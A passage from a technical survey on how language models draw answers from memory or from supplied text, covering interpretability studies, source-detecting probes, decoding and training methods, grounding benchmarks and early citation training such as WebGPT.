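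Geva and colleagues also converted the subject's vector into words, as if it were the last layer's output. For "Iron Man", the most probable words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 most probable tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The model seems to collect many facts about a subject before it uses the one needed to complete the sentence. The early MLPs supplied most of this information, and in about 70 percent of cases attention in the upper layers extracted the right item.

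### Doubts about where facts are stored

The two studies agree on the order of events, but Meng and colleagues place the MLPs that matter in the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues place them in the early ones. Part of this difference may be in how they name the layers, because layer 15 is in the first third of GPT-2's 48 layers. More importantly, Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and their attributes in the weights of the attention heads, so the MLPs do not hold all of a model's knowledge.

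The balance between MLPs and attention also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are key to recalling facts in GPT-style models, while facts are more concentrated in attention in models based on Qwen.

Augenstein reports a result from her research group that is harder to reconcile with the MLP account. The group applied neuron attribution, which ranks a network's individual units by their importance to a prediction, to tasks such as fact checking and question answering. Removing most MLP neurons changed the predictions little, and the group suggests that attention may hold more of the knowledge than earlier work assumed. However, the group examined only the MLP layers used for classification, to save computation, and a model that chooses between a few labels may need fewer stored facts than one that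 has to produce the word "Seattle". The result is a reason not to treat MLPs as the model's memory, but it doesn't refute the patching experiments.

This affects some attempts to measure memory directly. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a "parametric knowledge score", which converts a vector into word probabilities before and after an MLP and measures how much the probabilities differ. A large difference shows that the MLP changed the prediction. The score measures recall only to the extent that MLPs do the recalling and do little else, and the findings on Qwen and on removable neurons cast doubt on both assumptions.

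### Copying an answer from the text

A model can copy from its input without any stored fact about the subject. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism made of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose an input mentions the "Tessel Bridge" and later repeats "Tessel". At the first mention, one head adds to the vector for "Bridge" the information that the previous token was "Tessel". When "Tessel" appears again, the second head gives a high weight to "Bridge", which makes "Bridge" more probable as the next token. This works just as well for a made-up name. The paper argues that such heads play a major part in how large models use their input more generally.

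To find the attention heads that copy answers, researchers plant a sentence containing the answer in a long, irrelevant text. The usual score for a head, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains, is the share of the answer's tokens for which the head gives its highest weight to the same token in the planted sentence. These retrieval heads make up less than 5 percent of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). The score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, because it counts only word-for-word copying.

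Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, compared reading heads with recall heads in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how much each head contributed to answers taken from altered passages and to correct answers given without a passage, then selected the 100 heads at each extreme. Removing 20 reading heads lowered scores on questions with a passage, and removing 20 recall heads lowered scores on questions without one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drops ranged from 14 to 64 percent across tests, while removing random heads made almost no difference.

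Without its recall heads, Llama read about as well as before and followed false passages slightly more often. But removing its reading heads also hurt its answers from memory, probably because some of those heads process the question, which the model has to read even when it is given no passage.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested what information the heads carry. They took the output of recall heads from a sentence about one person and inserted it while Llama answered a question about someone else. Llama scored 38.8 percent for giving the first person's details, compared with 6.7 percent with random heads. When the researchers made the retrieval heads give more weight to a poem title hidden in a biography, Llama scored 93.5 percent for copying the title, compared with 15.9 percent with random heads.

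Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, found no such clear location for reading. They gave GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B passages supporting false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and used activation patching to find which components affected the answers. When a model ignored the passage, the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, as in the experiments on recall. When it followed the passage, no component stood out. They concluded that reading is spread across the network. However, they restored a token's values in all layers at once, which cannot reveal the role of a single head, so a few heads may do the copying even if the rest of reading depends on many parts of the model.

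### Heads that change sides

If some heads favor memory and others favor the text, strengthening or weakening one head should change the answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tried this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, using Pythia 1.4B and the false statements about capitals that Fouilhé and colleagues later used on 31 models. For each of the 384 heads, they calculated whether its output raised the score of the true capital or the false one. A head in layer 15 consistently favored the true capital, and a head in layer 19 favored the false one.

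They then multiplied the values that the layer-15 head passes on by a negative number, which reversed the head's effect. On almost 63,000 prompts, the share of answers taken from the text rose from 26 to 86 percent, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50 percent.

This worked as a switch between memory and text for only one subject. The layer-15 head promoted mostly geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer remembered answers, but also fewer answers from the text and more that were neither.

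Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can change even when the subject stays the same. They gave Google's Gemma 2B false statements about capitals, either as a single sentence or as a coherent paragraph with supporting details. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false capital in the single-sentence version. The figures are changes in that probability, in percentage points.

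| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

All four heads suppressed the text's answer when the model was given the single sentence, but two of them promoted it when the model was given the paragraph. Li and colleagues' explanation is that what a head does depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, which change with the passage.

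For the same reason, the effects of several changes do not add up. With the coherent paragraph, Gemma gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the most useful component raised this to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues had more success when they used only heads with a consistent effect in every kind of conflict. They ran the model once to record the output of those heads, then again with a scaled copy of that output added.

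Recall and reading can also use the same attention head. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studied how the small GPT-2 names the capital of a country. One head carries the country's name to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The same head is active in tasks that a model can solve from its input alone, so we can't tell from its activity whether the model is recalling or reading.

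These results rule out the simplest source detector, which would report when a known "memory head" is active. The same head might suppress the text's answer when the passage is one sentence long and promote it when the passage includes supporting details. A detector would have to combine information from many parts of the model, and researchers would have to test it on kinds of text outside its training data.

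### Detectors of the source

Most detectors are linear probes. A probe takes the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on from inside the model and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A positive score means "memory" and a negative score means "text". Researchers fit the probe's weights w and constant b to answers whose source is known. Such answers are hard to obtain, and researchers have used two methods to get them.

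In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They gave four models statements that contradicted the models' earlier answers, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and labeled each new answer by whether it matched the statement or the earlier answer. They trained the probe on some kinds of facts and tested it on others. Its best accuracy was 87 percent, for Pythia 1.4B, against 50 percent for guessing. The probe did better than chance even at the word "Japan", before the model had reached the question. It may therefore predict which source the model will use, perhaps from how the model processes the false claim, rather than detect which one it is using.

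Two other detectors were trained on conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. Monea and colleagues used measurements from activation patching to classify 4,000 answers by GPT-2 XL, half of which followed the passage. Their detector was right in 92.8 percent of the test cases, but these came from the same collection as the training cases. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a probe on retrieval heads, using altered passages based on those of Longpre and colleagues. Given one answer from the text and one from memory, the probe ranked them correctly 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. The attention weights of those heads also located the copied word in the passage in 84 to 97 percent of cases, so a user could check it.

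The second way is to make only one source available. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, asked each model about names in Wikipedia passages without showing it the passages. They then deleted the names the model knew, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to read them. This gave them about 25,000 labeled examples per model without any contradictions.

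The table shows how well their main probe classified answers at each answer's first token. Macro-F1 is a classifier score that gives equal weight to both kinds of answer. Here, guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages (macro-F1) | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| SQuAD, answer only in the text (accuracy) | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
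| WebQuestions, no text (accuracy) | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| False statements (macro-F1) | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.793 |
| False statements, probe by Tighidet and colleagues (macro-F1) | 0.640 | 0.745 | 0.757 |

The scores on SQuAD and WebQuestions overstate how well the probe can tell whether an answer came from the text or from memory. All the SQuAD answers came from the text and all the WebQuestions answers came from memory, so a detector that only checked whether the prompt had a passage would have been right every time. The test with false statements is harder because every prompt contains one, and scores on it fell to about 0.8. They were still higher than those of the probe trained on conflicts.

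Brink and colleagues checked whether their detector was relying on other shortcuts, as earlier researchers had done with reading tests. A program that saw only the words of the Wikipedia passages, with no data from inside the model, scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone partly revealed whether an answer came from memory or from the passage. When the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the detector attributed 92 percent of the answers to memory, which shows that it did more than check whether a passage was present. When the irrelevant passage contained the right answer, the detector's score fell to 0.72. A more complex detector fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

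A probe might also detect whether the model knows a fact rather than whether it used that fact to answer. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in order to measure how well a model has retained knowledge. Brink and colleagues tested their own probe for this problem, using questions that the model could answer both from memory and from the passage. The probe attributed 87.1 percent of these answers to the text, so it was not simply detecting stored facts.

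Users most need a detector when the passage and the model's memory agree, but nobody knows how many of the probe's verdicts in such cases were right. Researchers can label an answer's source when only one source is available or when the two disagree. When both give 1932, for example, researchers have no independent label to compare with the probe's verdict, and the answer may depend on both sources.

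Studies partly agree on which layers to examine. In all the model families that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the remembered answer and the answer from the text became clearly separable only in the second half of the layers. The probe by Brink and colleagues gave the most weight to layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen.

Even when the probe correctly identifies whether an answer came from memory or the passage, the answer may be wrong. Brink and colleagues found that errors were up to 70 percent more frequent when a model used an irrelevant passage although its memory held the answer, and about 30 percent more frequent when it used memory although only the passage held the answer. Models still made many errors when they used the right source. The probe also works poorly on answers that don't contain a clear name, and each model needs its own probe. Because the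 probe needs access to a model's internal values, people who use a commercial assistant through its website cannot run it themselves.

### From a remembered answer to a training document

If an answer did come from memory, a user might want to know which document the model learned it from. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again without a document and compare:

influence = log p(answer | trained with the document) − log p(answer | trained without it).

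Retraining a model without each document in turn would take as many training runs as there are documents. Influence methods, also called instance attribution, estimate the effect of leaving out a document without retraining, usually by calculating how training on it would have changed the weights. *TRAK* (2023) describes a way to test these methods on facts. Researchers take a model that has finished pre-training, train it further on a set of short abstracts and collect the questions that it answers correctly only afterwards. A good method should trace each of these answers to an abstract from which the model learned the fact.

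Augenstein points out that such methods still take a lot of computation and require full access to the model's weights, and that applying them to only part of the weights can give contradictory results. Her group found that training a model on the examples that an influence method ranked highest worked no better than training it on the same number of random ones, probably because the top examples were too similar to each other. Influence methods and neuron attribution explained the same predictions differently, but together they were better than either alone at finding cases in which a model had learned to rely on particular words, one of the shortcuts that raise scores on reading tests.

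Searching the training text takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training text, then ranks the documents that contain them by how well their words match (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026). The search uses a sorted index and halves the remaining range at each step, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. Building the index requires the complete training text, which most companies do not publish.

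An exact search can miss the true source if the wording has changed. The study of code snippets tested this by renaming variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its ranking score was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's, because the new names broke the text into short pieces that many documents share. The same problem arises when a model learns a fact from one sentence and states it in different words.

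The matches may also be mostly outside the model's decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. About 86 percent of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision. Decisions are too short to contain much of the matching text, but a user would still mostly find sources for the wording around the judgment.

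Even a perfect match does not prove that a document caused the answer. The words "opened in 1932" must appear on thousands of pages about other bridges, theaters and railway stations. A page about the Tessel Bridge is a better candidate, but the model may have learned the date from another page or copied it from the passage in its input. If hundreds of pages give the date, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer, even though together they taught the model the fact. The clearest evidence of cause comes from experiments with invented facts, like the one by Gaber and colleagues, because a model can only have learned such a fact from the documents the researchers added.

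## Training and prompting models to answer from the text, 2022 to 2026

The source of a model's answer is hard to identify afterward, so researchers have also tried to control it in advance. In 2021, training T5 on passages with substituted names had already made it rely less on memory. But the model still gave only one answer, so users could not see whether its memory disagreed with the text.

### One answer from the text and one from memory

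Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give two labeled answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. They made several training examples from each question by changing or removing the passage. One question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. With the original passage, both answers are Ukraine. If "Brazil" replaces "Ukraine" in the passage, the answer from the text becomes Brazil and the answer from memory remains Ukraine. If the passage is missing or unrelated to the question, the answer from the text should be "unanswerable" and the answer from memory is still Ukraine.

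After this training, the largest T5 took its first answer from an altered passage in 84.9 percent of cases, compared with 66.8 percent after ordinary training. Its accuracy on original passages fell slightly, from 79.3 to 78.1 percent. Training on altered passages also taught the model to decline to answer when the passage was unrelated to the question, which it did 99.5 percent of the time, up from 35.6 percent without them. A passage about the right subject that lacks the answer would be a harder test.

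A version that gave only the answer from the text did just as well on altered passages, so adding a second answer, meant to come from memory, did not make the model better at answering from the text. The second answer is meant to show the user when the text and the model's memory conflict, but it did not come from memory alone. It was right in 31.1 percent of cases with no passage and in 74.9 percent with the original passage, so the model must often have copied it from the text. Even with an altered passage, it was right in 44.7 percent of cases, perhaps because the rest of the passage still contained hints. A user therefore can't treat agreement between the two answers as independent confirmation.

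Memory sometimes influenced the first answer too. When an altered passage named Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model gave "Johnny Depp" for both answers. Much of what the model recalled came from the extra training rather than from pre-training. When it had no passage and the answer to the question had not appeared in that training, its second answer was right only 7.4 percent of the time.

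### Favoring words that the text makes more probable

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method that requires no training. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the text before each new word, and gives every candidate word the score

p(word | text, question) × [p(word | text, question) / p(word | question)]^α.

Both probabilities also depend on what the model has already written of the answer. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores turns the scores back into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and at 0 the model behaves as usual.

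In one example, the text lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the LLaMA model answers that the country has won two. Suppose that "Two" and "Three" are the only candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Word | With the text | Without the text | Score at α = 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.8 |

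The text made "Three" four times as probable, which was not enough to overcome the model's memory. The correction makes it the clear favorite.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with altered passages. The share of answers that LLaMA 30B took from the passage rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. Its accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. FLAN-T5 11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, started higher and gained less. Its share of answers taken from altered passages rose from 73.0 to 77.1 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions.

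The method roughly doubles the computation. It can also promote a wrong word, because it raises the score of any word the passage makes more probable, whether or not the passage supports it as the answer. Suppose a passage says only that work on the Tessel Bridge began in 1928, and the user asks when the bridge opened. Without the passage, the model gives 1932, the correct year, a probability of 0.95 and 1928 a probability of 0.05. With the passage, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At α = 1, the scores are 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.67 for 1932 and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.8 for 1928. The model would now answer 1928, although 1932 was more probable both with and without the passage.

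A smaller α reduces this risk but also weakens the correction where it is needed. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that a model's reliance on the text should be finely adjustable because texts vary in quality. A person or a program would still have to judge the text before choosing the setting.

### Answering from a selected passage alone

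A stricter approach is to hide most of the text before the model answers. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) divided the task into three steps. First, without seeing the question, the model adds notes in brackets to explain words that depend on earlier sentences. Next, it reads the question and selects a short span of the annotated passage. Finally, it answers from the question and that span alone. For a question about who revived Eshmun, the span begins "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun", where the note supplies a name missing from the original sentence.

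To train this system, the researchers had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write notes and select spans. They kept only the cases where PaLM came close to the right answer both from the full passage and from the span alone, then trained a smaller model on them. The table gives the smaller model's exact-match accuracy on SQuAD and on QuoRef, a test that often requires working out who or what a phrase refers to.

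| What the model sees when it answers | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 83.2 | 80.4 |
| Selected span with notes | 82.2 | 68.2 |
| Selected span without notes | 82.2 | 51.9 |

Hiding the passage barely lowered the score on SQuAD, where a single sentence usually contains the answer. It lowered the score on QuoRef by 12.2 points, and would have lowered it by 28.5 without the notes. Most errors occurred because the span did not contain the answer. Some questions require combining facts from several parts of the passage, so no single sentence would have been enough.

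The span can also help people check an answer. Eisenstein and colleagues asked raters to judge answers to 470 QuoRef questions, chosen so that all three systems gave the same answer to each question and half of the answers were right. Raters who saw only the passage took a median of 322 seconds for a set of five questions. Highlighting the span saved about 21 seconds, and highlighting it with notes saved about 36. The raters' odds of judging correctly also rose, by about 27 percent with the highlighted span and 17 percent with the span and notes. The differences between the two kinds of help could be due to chance.

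To test whether the models answered from memory, the researchers swapped names in the SQuAD passages, for example replacing Winston Churchill with Patti Smith. F1 fell by only 3 to 4 points, and exact match hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on the passage. But the model that saw the full passage did about as well on this test, so the result does not show that hiding the passage made models rely less on memory.

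Even this design cannot prevent answers from memory, because a pre-trained model carries out every step. The model that writes the notes could add a remembered name that is not in the passage. The model that selects the span could recall the answer first and then look for a sentence that contains it. The last step can also draw on memory. When the span lacked the necessary information, the model often made up the missing details. An automatic checker found that the span supported the answer in 81 percent of cases on SQuAD and 64 percent on QuoRef. Unlike an ordinary model's explanation, the pipeline does guarantee that the answering step received nothing from the passage except the span.

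### Declining when the text is not enough

The first version of SQuAD did not test whether a model could decline to answer, because every question had an answer in its paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowd workers wrote each of these questions so that its paragraph contained a plausible but wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whales, which it does not name. The question asks for the treaty's name, and a system that matches words and answer types will give the name of the Act.

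The best of the three systems tested had an F1 of 85.8 percent on the old test and 66.3 percent on the new one, where people scored 89.5 percent. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9 percent on the new test. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrases the workers had in mind. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a system based on BERT had reached 83 percent by 2019.

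In SQuAD 2.0, a system should decline to answer whenever the paragraph lacks the answer. Deciding when to decline is harder for an assistant that may also use its memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it contains the information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the text to be true, so a program can apply it without knowing the right answer. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency in 115 difficult cases, it agreed with human labels 93 percent of the time.

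Models declined to answer less often when they were given passages. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6 percent with them. The rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. Some of this fall is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of a text makes models more confident.

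Requiring a model to decline whenever the text is insufficient would prevent many of these errors but also remove correct answers. Leading models answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases with insufficient text. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the text supplied part of the answer and the model remembered the rest. For example, one question was which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to remember the role.

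Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgment about the text with the model's own estimate that its answer was right. A simple statistical formula turned the two into a risk of error, and the system declined to answer when that risk exceeded a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2 to 10 percent. A hospital, for example, could set a strict threshold and accept fewer answers. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) also predict whether each answer is faithful to the passages, so that a product can switch to a fallback when an answer is predicted to be unfaithful.

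Newer models have replaced those that Joren and colleagues tested. In closed-book tests from October 2026, current models still differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Those rates do not show what the same models do when given a text that has too little information to answer the question, since adding passages changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate by 81 percentage points.

### How assistant training changes the balance

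Instruction tuning helps turn a raw model into an assistant by training it on examples of requests and good responses. Many of the requests come with a text, so this training should teach the model to use the text it is given. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that models got better at this at first and then worse. They measured how often Llama 2 7B followed texts that contradicted its memory as it trained on TULU, a common instruction dataset. The rate rose from 30 to 60 percent, then fell to about 35 percent, while scores on standard tests kept improving. Pythia and Mistral models showed the same rise and fall.

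The researchers first ruled out two simple explanations. Removing training examples about countries and capitals did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals, so the model had not merely memorized those facts. Keeping only the examples that came with a text did not prevent the fall either.

The cause was examples in which the text repeats what the model already knows. Suppose a text says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has to read the text. If the text is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from memory. Early in training, it makes large errors on questions like the one about Emmy, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. Once those errors are small, examples like the one about Einstein have more influence, and the model can improve on them by relying on memory. For a simplified model with a single layer,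 Goyal and colleagues proved that the ratio

p(text's answer) / [p(text's answer) + p(remembered answer)]

rises after the first training step and falls after the second. When they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model found easiest to predict without the text, its reliance on the text hardly fell.

Such filtering is difficult when a training set does not separate the text from the request, so Goyal and colleagues also tried adding altered passages. When they added examples equal to 10 percent of Alpaca, another set of instructions, the model followed altered biographies more often. It did no better when asked to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 percent. They say accuracy fell because SQuAD's answers are true and the new examples discouraged true answers.

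*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also traces the problem to the training data. Examples that depend on a supplied text were rare in the three instruction sets it examined. Marking those examples with a special indicator during training improved the models' later use of supplied texts.

Relying less on a text can be sensible, as when a model rejects a false statement given without evidence. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared raw and instruction-tuned models from three families and found that the tuned ones accepted short false statements much less often. When a coherent passage offered evidence for the false answer, both kinds followed it in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Rejecting unsupported falsehoods does not fully explain the earlier result, because Goyal and colleagues also saw reliance fall on longer fictional passages and on the instruction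 about famous sayings, where the user's wish is clear. Llama 2's reliance rose from 30 to 60 percent during training and then fell to 35, so comparing only the start and end would have missed most of the change.

Developers can instead reward answers for agreeing with the text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A related method, preference optimization, makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) first trained a model on examples that required it to keep strictly to supplied claims, then used preference optimization, which improved the result further.

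Rewarding a model for answers that agree with a passage does not necessarily teach it to read the passage. If the passage gives 1932 as the year the Tessel Bridge opened, and the model has already memorized that date, a remembered answer gets the same reward as one taken from the passage. Changing the year in the passage to 1935 means that only the answer taken from the passage gets the reward, but the model is then rewarded for repeating a false statement. Passages about invented bridges would avoid both problems, because the model has no memory of those bridges. The model would still have to learn when to trust a real passage less.

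### No clear winner

Each of these methods did well on the problem it was meant to solve. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on the same questions, using 11 models, some of undisclosed size and the rest with up to 111 billion parameters. One method was extra training and another was a better prompt. A third had copies of the model check whether the passage was relevant and the answer faithful to it. Two others suppressed attention heads that favor either memory or the text, and the last two adjusted word probabilities in ways similar to context-aware decoding.

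The questions came from CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, the collection of fact-checked claims. Some passages contained the right answer, some contradicted the model's memory, and some were irrelevant. With the first two kinds, a model scored a point for giving the passage's answer. With an irrelevant passage, it scored a point for repeating the answer it had given without any text, even if that answer was wrong. The test therefore measures how well a model controls whether it answers from the passage or from memory, not whether its answers are true.

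On Natural Questions and DRUID, each method's average gain across all kinds of passage was close to zero. Methods that made models follow contradicting passages more often also made them follow irrelevant ones more often, and methods that reduced one also reduced the other. The table shows the combinations of model and method with the best trade-offs on Natural Questions. No other combination did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

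| Model and method | Used relevant passages (%) | Resisted irrelevant passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, extra training | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned, adjusted probabilities | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, adjusted probabilities | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned, checking by copies | 59.1 | 73.3 |

Results on CounterFact's short artificial statements were misleading. Better prompts, extra training and suppressing memory heads all brought models close to a perfect score on the statements that contradicted their memory, but brought no comparable gain on the other two collections. One of those, DRUID, had fewer than 20 irrelevant passages among the 4,302 in its test set, too few to measure reliably how well models resist irrelevant text.

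Augenstein, a coauthor, said the comparison had "no clear winner". Better prompts and checking by copies were the most stable methods, with no large losses on any kind of passage. A good prompt is also cheap, so it is a reasonable first choice for a developer who can't predict what a search will return. With extra training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched a 32-billion-parameter one that used none of the methods on Natural Questions, but the training might do more harm than good in a product whose searches return many irrelevant results.

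### How well assistants keep to a document

In most of these experiments the answer is a name or a date, while users often want a longer answer about a long document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests such answers on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Other language models judge each response in two stages. They first reject responses that do not fulfill the request, so that a model can't succeed by saying very little. They then check whether the document supports every claim in the remaining responses. A response with one unsupported claim fails, even if the claim is true.

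Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest early score, 83.6 percent, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A second version with improved judges followed in December 2025, and its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The table shows some of Cheng and colleagues' published results next to the same models' scores on closed-book questions.

| Model | Keeping to the document | Closed-book recall |
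|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |

The best model failed on about a quarter of the requests. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept to the document less often, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to today's assistants.

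The judges may also make the kind of error the test is meant to find. Sun and colleagues warn that a language model's memory can bias its evaluation of answers. A judge might accept a claim that matches its memory even though the document does not contain it.

### What a model loses when it ignores its memory

Supplied text can displace useful knowledge even in a model not trained to favor it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that when six models were given a passage before a question they could already answer, they disregarded their remembered answers more than 60 percent of the time, whether or not the passage was relevant. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* might not do so after reading a passage about medieval poetry. Pushing a model further toward the text would make this worse. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the text can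 help when the answer should come from it, but does harm when the model should rely on its own knowledge.

Training can also leave a model with less knowledge to fall back on. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, compared models trained on requests with accompanying texts to models trained on requests alone. The models trained with texts followed them more closely but stored less knowledge in their weights and relied on it less. This may matter little in a product that always searches for passages, except when a search returns nothing useful.

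*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found a similar dependence in small artificial tasks. Models learned rules, such as operations on strings of characters, from inputs that also contained worked examples. As the number of examples per input grew, models relied more on copying the pattern in the examples and less on a rule stored in their weights. When the researchers supplied misleading examples, performance on some tasks fell almost to chance. Arithmetic with remainders was unaffected, so the dependence arose only where using the examples was easier than learning the rule.

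Training a model to answer from the text can also make it worse at following general instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna-7B, an early open assistant, on tasks that required it to keep to a supplied text. The model became more faithful to texts, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9 percent. Its shorter responses explained only part of the drop, because the score also fell considerably among responses of similar length.

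## Citations as a way to check answers, 2021 to 2026

No training method guarantees that a particular answer comes from the text. Developers can also have the model show its evidence, so that a reader can check the answer without trusting the model's memory. They began training large models to do this in 2021, and search products with citations had millions of users by 2023. A citation helps only if the source supports the answer and somebody looks at the source.

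### Training models to quote

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model wrote commands to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Each time it quoted a passage, the software saved the passage with the page's title and domain name. When the model stopped browsing, it received the question and the saved passages and wrote its answer.

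Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People first used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, which the model learned to imitate. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56 percent of the time. They preferred them to the top Reddit answers 69 percent of the time, even with the references removed.

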